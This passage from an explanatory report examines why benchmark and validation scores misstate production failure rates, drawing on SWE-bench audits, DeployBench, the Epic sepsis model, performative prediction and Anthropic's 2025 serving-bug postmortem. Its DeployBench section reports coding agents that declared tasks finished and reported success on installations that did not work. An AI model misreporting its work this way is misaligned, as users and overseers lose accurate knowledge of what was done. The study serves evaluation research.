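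METR also looked at whether the gap was widening. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests despite a fault in their core function. Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that hadn't led the field at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the study is weak evidence about the trend.

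### When software runs but does the wrong thing

A program can start without an error message and still be useless for its purpose. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 pieces of research software. An agent received a scientific paper, its code and a clean virtual machine, and had to install everything needed to run a particular experiment from the paper.

A hidden checking program then ran a short version of the experiment. A general check searched the logs for crashes, missing components and similar errors. If it found none, a task-specific check looked for evidence that the experiment had worked, such as the right output files. Five models made one attempt at each task:

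| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the general check | 82 |
| Passed the general check, failed the task-specific one | 99 |
| Passed both | 74 |

The 99 runs in the middle row make up 54.7% of the 181 failures. With only the general check, the benchmark's success rate would have been 68% instead of 29%. The general check is far cruder than a normal test suite, though, so 54.7% is not an estimate of how often tested code fails.

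The agents often overlooked the problem too. In 102 of the failed runs, the agent decided for itself that it was finished, and in 60 of these it reported success. One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. The agent tested the installation on a toy model, saw the test pass and stopped. The paper's real experiment crashed because it needed a software package that the agent had never installed.

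Coding agents write their own tests and use them to choose between patches. Researchers usually judge such tests by whether they fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) argues that good tests must also accept other correct patches and reject wrong ones, and it assembles 619 tasks with patches from many agents to measure both. An agent can also build the same misunderstanding into its code and its tests. If it misreads an issue as asking for prices without tax, it may write a function that leaves out the tax and a test that expects the same wrong total.

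### Tests that reject working code

Test scores can also be too low. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make diagrams show type information from the code. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch can produce correct diagrams and still fail every test.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. The tests for 35.5% of the tasks required a particular way of writing the fix, and the tests for 18.8% checked for features that the description didn't mention.

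These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since 362 tasks were not audited. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI-assisted reviewers judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. In a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

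OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Pro are too strict, while others cover so little that incomplete fixes pass. The best score on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

A test that is too strict can fail a sound patch from a model that works the problem out, yet pass a patch from a model that remembers the human fix. One Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, noting in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also found that every model it probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. In the original SWE-bench, models sometimes didn't need to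 remember the fix. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 passing patches and found that in about a third of cases the issue or its comments contained the solution.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Two language models read each task's description and tests and judged whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. On tasks where the right judgment was already known, the models jointly flagged 89% of those whose tests human auditors had found too strict and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

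A low success rate could mean that the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests and reran 2,186 failed patches. This time 61% passed, enough to raise each agent's score by 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

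METR's maintainers found much less of this problem. They reviewed patches for 27 issues, all of which had failed the tests, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. But 27 issues are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and METR's set included weaker models, whose patches probably failed for good reasons more often. The maintainers also considered code quality, so they could reject a patch that worked.

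Stricter tests lowered the top agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 14.6 points on average, while looser ones raised them by 7 to 12. The errors from accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones may therefore partly cancel out in a benchmark score. They don't cancel out in training, because each patch gets its own reward, so training reinforces wrong patches that pass and discourages correct ones that fail.

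### From passing tests to bugs in shipped software

Even if AI tools make each release more reliable, users can still meet more bugs. Suppose a company used to publish 100 releases a year with an average of one defect each. With AI tools, it publishes twice as many, and defects per release fall by 20%:

```
before: 100 releases × 1.0 defects = 100 defects
after:  200 releases × 0.8 defects = 160 defects
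```

Total defects rise by 60%. To keep the total at 100, the company would have to halve the number of defects per release.

Whether the code has become more reliable depends on the size of the releases. If each release contains half as much code as before, the company is shipping the same amount of code per year with 60% more defects, so the code is less reliable per line even though each release has fewer defects. If the releases are as large as before, the code is more reliable per line, but engineers still have 60% more defects to repair.

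Records of code changes can show part of this problem. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose number of pull requests had doubled, while the share merged and the share later reverted, or undone, stayed flat. A flat revert rate on twice as many changes means about twice as many reverts. Counting reverts also misses some bugs, because engineers often repair a fault with a further change, and some faults go unnoticed. Nor can such records alone establish that a tool caused the increase, since developers may take up AI tools just as they move to a busier project.

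Surveys cover more organisations but rely on what people say about their own work. DORA, a Google research programme, linked greater use of AI to less stable delivery in both its 2024 and 2025 surveys of software professionals. Less stable delivery means that more changes caused failures or needed unplanned repairs. AI tools may have caused this, perhaps by encouraging larger or more frequent changes. But teams under pressure to deliver quickly may be more likely both to adopt AI and to ship faulty code, and a survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

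Companies that sell coding tools can see how thousands of customers use them, so they can detect patterns too small for an outside study to find. But they choose which customers and measures to report, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Customers who adopt a tool early may also differ from everyone else.

The clearest way to find out whether AI tools cause more bugs is to randomly assign which tasks developers may use them for, then count the defects in each group after the same length of time. METR's 2025 randomised trial found that experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks with AI, but it did not measure how often their code later failed.

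## How production inputs come to differ from the validation set

A company that buys a coding agent will use it on its own code, not on the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Even flawless tests for those projects would measure the failure rate only on similar work. Every validation set has the same limit, because a team builds it from data it already has, and users can later send inputs unlike that data.

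The general name for such a difference is *distribution shift*. Write X for an input and Y for its correct answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits up in two ways:

```
P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)
```

Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, a set of Stanford course notes, defines three kinds of shift by which of these parts changes:

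| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A test that detects COVID-19 from coughs learns from recordings made in quiet hospital rooms, then receives noisy ones from people's phones |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | Before the pandemic, people who searched for "Wuhan" probably wanted travel information; afterwards they wanted to read about COVID-19 |

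Label shift, such as a rise in the share of patients who have flu, can make a model's probabilities badly wrong even if flu's symptoms stay the same. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having it. If 30% of patients have flu, that chance is 77%. A model trained when 5% of patients had flu will still predict 30% for a patient with a fever after the share rises.

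A team can also cause a shift by accident, for instance if its software starts recording ages in months after the model was trained on ages in years. Huyen cites an executive at a monitoring company who estimated that human error caused 80% of the shifts his service detected. That is one person's estimate, but it is a good reason to look for bugs before attributing a shift to users, since either can trigger a statistical alarm on the incoming data.

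### Error in each group and the share of each group

If a team sorts inputs into groups, the overall error rate is an average weighted by how common each group is:

```
error rate = sum over groups of (share of inputs in the group × error rate in the group)
```

Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the old one on common inputs but somewhat more on rare ones. Suppose also that rare inputs make up 5% of the validation set and 20% of production traffic.

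| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on common inputs | 1% | 0.5% |
| Error on rare inputs | 20% | 24% |
| Error on the validation set | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% | 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 24% = 1.68% |
| Error in production | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% | 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 24% = 5.2% |

The team sees errors fall by 14% and releases the new model, which then fails more often than the old one would have. The new model is better only when rare inputs make up less than one ninth (about 11%) of the total.

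The support assistant described earlier also failed more often after an upgrade, but it had improved on both routine and hard requests, so it would have beaten its predecessor on any fixed mix of the two. In the new example, which model is better depends on the mix. Training can easily make a model better on some inputs and worse on others because it reduces the average loss, as with the decisive tokens in the tax letter.

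If the share of rare inputs in production grew from 5% to 20% just as the team switched models, the error rate would rise from 1.95% to 5.2%. The change in inputs would account for 2.85 points of the 3.25-point increase and the new model for 0.4, so going back to the old model would only lower the error rate to 4.8%.

A team that knows the production shares can correct its validation score by counting each rare example four times (20% / 5%) and each common one 0.84 times (80% / 95%). This changes the new model's error rate from 1.68% to 5.2%. Huyen describes the same *importance weighting* as a way to train models. The correction works only if the error rate within each group is the same in validation and production, so it can't correct for concept drift. It also needs enough rare examples. A validation set of 1,000 would contain 50, and the difference between error rates of 20% and 24% would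 be 10 mistakes versus 12. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of input that are missing from the validation set.

### Models with the same score can behave differently

Two models with the same validation score can also respond differently to a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). A team can't use the validation score to choose among these models.

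Researchers, most of them at Google, trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. All 50 did almost equally well on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The researchers then ran *stress tests* on them, including tests on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

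| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their small differences on ImageNet did little to predict which would perform best on the damaged images, since every confidence interval for the correlations between the two sets of results included zero.

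D'Amour and colleagues saw something similar in ten copies of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain the difference.

The damaged photographs came from the benchmark's highest severity level, and few products receive images that bad. The much smaller spread on ObjectNet may be closer to what a typical change of setting produces. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a random seed can affect behaviour in ways a validation score doesn't measure. A team can train several copies and choose among them with tests that resemble the conditions it expects.

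### When the validation set is too easy

A validation set can also be easier than production, for example because it contains near-duplicates of training examples. If a hospital has ten scans of each patient and assigns scans to training and validation at random, most patients will appear in both. A model can then do well on the validation scans partly by recognising patients. The same problem arises when copies of a news article, or messages from one conversation, are split between training and validation.

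Suppose 30% of the validation examples have a near-copy in the training data. After longer training, a model has memorised more of those copies but has become slightly worse on new inputs:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Error on examples with a near-copy | 6% | 0.5% |
| Error on new examples | 10% | 11% |
| Validation error | 8.8% | 7.85% |

If production inputs are all new, the failure rate rises from 10% to 11% while the validation error falls. The team can avoid this mismatch by putting all the data from one patient, customer or conversation in either the training set or the validation set, not both. If the model will handle future data, the team can also train on earlier months and validate on later ones.

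*Leakage* more generally means that the data contains information about the answer that the model won't have in production. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was a good clue in the stored photographs. A doctor using the model to help make a diagnosis might not have drawn anything yet. Using the ink improves the validation score, so this fault, unlike the differences between seeds, would probably appear in every well-trained copy.

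### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used hospital model shows how several of these problems can occur together. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

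Researchers usually judge sepsis prediction models by the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

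Different patients explain only part of the gap. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), gives the explanation of Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after clinicians had stepped in. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered the question behind it less useful.

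Leakage may also have contributed. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists leakage among the possible reasons for the original model's poor results, along with its labels and limited ability to generalise.

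Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would also miss more patients, and it can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Separate evidence suggests that the mix of patients matters. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

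The mix of patients also changed abruptly in early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. But daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. If hospitals had lost only patients who wouldn't have set off an alert, and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen only to 14%, so the rest of the increase must have come from additional alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't check how many alerts were correct, so the increase alone doesn't show that the model had become less accurate.

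Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. But at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

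*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's AUC can depend heavily on who is in the test set. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, the new version of the model had an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. More than two thirds of these were emergency visits by people who then went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Ranking patients is easier when most of them are fairly healthy. The AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

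As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The case is good evidence that a model's accuracy in a particular hospital can be far from its reported accuracy. The newer version did better at all four health systems, so the case isn't an example of failures increasing while validation improved.

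### Whether better models stay better

A team choosing between two models needs to know only which will do better in production. If a shift in production inputs lowers both models' scores but keeps their order, the team can still safely pick the model with the better validation score.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models on familiar and shifted data, including satellite pictures and photographs from wildlife cameras. Accuracy on the familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on the shifted data across different model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificially damaged images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides.

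The 2026 sepsis results fit this pattern, since the second version beat the first everywhere. But the first version's best result (0.84) was higher than the second's worst (0.82). The second version scored consistently higher only when both were tested on the same patients, so a hospital that compared published figures from different places could have picked the wrong one.

The random-seed experiment is also compatible with a strong overall trend. A plot of models whose accuracy runs from 50% to 90% can follow a clear line even if each model lies a few points off it. Suppose one training method is expected to do better than another on pixelated photographs, but each method's results vary between seeds by 2.4 points, as ResNet-50's did. A model trained with the better method will beat one trained with the other about 93% of the time if the expected lead is 5 points, but only about 62% of the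 time if it is 1 point. The overall trend is therefore least useful for comparing models that are close together, as they are in most decisions about whether to release an update.

The ranking of models can also change systematically. In the example of common and rare inputs, the new model gains on one group and loses on the other, so a large enough shift toward the group where it loses will always reverse the ranking. Lourie and colleagues' models trained on C4 and RedPajama also changed order when the validation text changed. Accuracy on the line is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for models that learned from the same data and differ a lot in quality. It is much less safe when a team has changed the training data or when the new model has got worse on some group of inputs.

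### When the model changes its own data

A deployed model can also cause the shift. Huyen gives the example of a music service that puts the songs it ranks highest at the top of the page. Suppose two songs are equally good, and listeners click the song in first place 10% of the time and the song in second place 5% of the time. If song A starts out ranked slightly higher, the service will record twice as many clicks for it as for the other. The next model will learn that A is better, and a validation set drawn from the same clicks will confirm it. Showing some songs in random positions breaks this loop but gives some listeners worse recommendations.

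*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank charges borrowers more interest if it predicts they are likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the true risk:

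```
actual default rate = 8% + 0.4 × predicted default rate
```

The bank's first model learns from old loans and predicts 8%. The bank then retrains it on each new set of results:

| Round | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 13.2% |

Each model exactly matches the default rate in the stored loans it learned from but underestimates the rate in the next set. The gap shrinks with each retraining until the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 8% / (1 − 0.4), or 13.3%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it. Validation and production results now match, but 13.3% of borrowers default, compared with the 8% who would have defaulted at the normal interest rate.

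Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the model's influence is small and the loss function is well behaved, and show that it can fail otherwise. If each percentage point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of actual risk, the predictions would go from 8% to 17.6% to 29.1% and keep climbing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist when the influence is strong.

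*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence in a simple model of this kind. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. In the runaway bank example, a penalty of 0.5 makes the predicted default rate settle at 26.7%, but the actual rate settles at 40%. If predictions influence everyone equally, the method recovers the part of the pattern that doesn't depend on the model, such as which borrowers are safer. That may be enough to rank videos, but a bank also needs the predicted default rate to be accurate.

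Language models can enter a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that retraining converges if the amount of generated text is small enough.

Feedback can even make a harmful model look more accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, although they are the ones it helps. With invented numbers and equally large groups, the result could look like this:

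| | Before, when everyone gets treatment | After, when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 25% |
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Average survival | 50% | 42.5% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A model's AUC can rise when its use leads to more patient deaths, because those deaths make its predictions come true. AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how such preventive treatment distorts the labels that hospitals later use to judge a model.

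The 2026 validation of the sepsis model faced the opposite risk, that alerts could make the model look more accurate than it was. Its definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores.

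## How the system that serves users can differ from the model that was tested

A team can test a model on exactly the inputs users will send and still misjudge how often it will fail. Engineers can change almost any part of the serving stack without changing the weights, so users may get worse answers while the validation loss stays the same.

### The path of a request

When someone asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the product gives the model the system prompt, followed by the earlier conversation and the new message. It also applies settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. Because the system prompt is included with every request, adding a line to it can affect every later answer.

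A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, so the software running it has to shorten long conversations. It may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If someone tells a recipe assistant about a nut allergy in the first message, and the software drops that message forty turns later, the assistant may suggest almonds. Tests that use only short conversations would not reveal this problem.

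A router sends each request to one of many servers, which may have different chips or settings. Servers often keep a *cache* of their work on the earlier part of a conversation so that they don't have to repeat it.

The chips compute the model's probabilities with rounded numbers. Many use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

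```
(256 + 1) + 1 = 256     (257 rounds to 256 both times)
256 + (1 + 1) = 258
```

Two kinds of chip may add the same numbers in a different order, and so may one chip when it handles more requests at once. The order affects rounding, which is usually harmless. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one is selected, even at temperature 0, and a different token early on can lead to a different answer.

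After the sampling code picks a token, the model repeats the calculation for the next one. If the model calls a tool, such as a search of the customer's files, the tool's output becomes part of the context. If the search used to return 20 results and now returns 5, the agent may never read the file that contains the bug.

### Features that training and live service compute differently

Systems that rank ads or score loan applications usually work from *features*, which are numbers computed from records, such as how many orders a restaurant has had today. For training, a program typically computes them in bulk from stored data, but in live service, different code often has to produce them within milliseconds. If the two programs give different values for the same case, engineers call the difference *training-serving skew*. It can arise even if the world hasn't changed since training.

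Suppose the training program counts a restaurant's orders since midnight San Francisco time, but the live code counts them since midnight UTC, which is 5 pm in San Francisco in summer. At 6 pm, the live code might count only 5 of a restaurant's 40 orders that day, so the model would rank it as if it were nearly empty. The validation score doesn't reflect this error because the same program produces the training and validation examples.

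Timing can also make live inputs differ from the stored data used in testing. The stored data may include corrections that arrived a day late, while the live model can use only what is available when the request comes in. Some live features may be hours old because a program refreshes them overnight. If a database responds too slowly, the live code may fill in a zero.

A new model can gain the most offline from exactly the features that are least reliable live. Here is an invented case in which only the new model uses a feature that is always up to date in the stored data but out of date for a quarter of live requests:

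| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error when the feature is up to date | 10% | 8% |
| Error when the feature is out of date | 10% | 20% |
| Offline error | 10% | 8% |
| Live error | 10% | 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 20% = 11% |

Errors fall by a fifth offline but rise by a tenth in production. The new model would be better only if the feature were out of date for less than a sixth of requests.

Song, Miao and Kumar (2024), in *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*, call a gap between offline evaluation and live performance a common and persistent problem in the industry. Their team at the delivery company DoorDash saw this gap in its latest few ad-ranking models.

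Teams can avoid much of the mismatch between training and live feature values by recording the values the live system used, then training and validating on those records. But a team that wants to add a new feature must then compute it live for weeks before collecting enough data to train on.

When an ad system chooses ads in stages, an improvement measured offline can also fail to reach users. A fast model may narrow a million ads to 500, and a slower one then picks the few that people see. If the fast model gets better at finding good ads but the slower one keeps ranking the same ads first, users will see no improvement. The fast model's training data can also be unrepresentative, since people can click only on ads that passed both stages, while the live model has to score all million.

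### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Language models have no hand-built features of this kind, but the systems that serve them are at least as complicated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded some answers from Claude, its family of language models, between early August and mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed the problems entirely to bugs in its infrastructure and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

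Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it through its own service and the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic aims to give users equally good answers on all three.

On 5 August, the router began mistakenly sending some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic reports that these servers gave worse responses but doesn't explain why.

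A fault in 0.8% of requests barely affects an average. Suppose 2% of answers normally fail, but 10% fail on the wrong servers:

```
0.8% misrouted: 0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 10% = 2.06%
16% misrouted:  0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 10%  = 3.28%
```

By the sample-size formula for comparing two versions, a team would need about 760,000 graded answers from each period to reliably detect the rise to 2.06%, but only about 2,500 to detect the rise to 3.28%.

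Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Coding sessions involve many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The requests weren't independent, though, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 400 of the 50,000 requests are misrouted. If the router picked a server independently for each request, about 330 users would be affected, most of them once. If it always kept each user on the same server, 8 users would have all their requests misrouted and the other 992 would notice nothing. Anthropic's router was somewhere in between,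 which helps explain why some users complained bitterly while others saw normal performance.

Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google Vertex AI. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished by 16 September on its own service and Vertex AI, and by 18 September on Bedrock.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on the TPU servers behind its own service. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

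### How the most probable token could disappear

The remaining fault was in the code that picks each token. This code ignores very unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense. It uses *top-p sampling*, which ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999) and draws one of them at random. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the ranking must combine data from many chips.

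In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, the setting at which the system should always choose it. They added a workaround for that case and later traced the fault to rounding. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Two steps could then assign the highest probability to different tokens.

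A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a token can vanish this way. One step calculates the highest probability in 32-bit precision and gets 0.4007. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses bf16 values, which round 0.4007 to 0.4004. Because 0.4004 is below the 0.4007 threshold, the code discards the most likely token.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the rounding problem. The engineers believed this fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in *approximate top-k*, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. It can make small mistakes among the least probable tokens it returns, which shouldn't affect quality. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it returned completely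 wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", removing the most probable next word, "all", would raise the probability of "the" from 33% to 59%, "your" from 15% to 27% and "that" from 8% to 14%. The damage can be worse in program code, where the model may assign a 99.9% probability to a closing bracket. If the bracket is removed, the system has to choose among tokens that had a combined probability of only 0.1%.

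Even computing the loss on the live servers wouldn't have exposed this bug, because it acted only after the model had computed its probabilities. That check might have exposed the fault that produced the stray Thai characters, because that fault altered the probabilities.

The top-k bug was also very hard to reproduce. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug, and then Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model. Anthropic also switched to an exact top-k method, whose performance penalty turned out to be much smaller than it used to be,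 and moved some other calculations to 32-bit numbers.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's usual release checks did not catch the faults in time. The company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had engineers try the system, and released each change to a small "canary" group of users first.

Anthropic says tests can miss errors in production partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a wrong token breaks a line of code, Claude may see the error message and repair the line, so the task still passes. The session is slower and messier for the user, but the pass rate doesn't measure that.

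Short test answers would make such a fault even harder to find. If the sampling code hypothetically dropped the most likely token once in every 10,000 tokens, about 10% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one error. On a multiple-choice test with one-token answers, the fault would affect about one question in 10,000.

Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. User reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and engineers had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, they didn't immediately suspect a seemingly routine change made that day to how work was spread across servers. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the failures.

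Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

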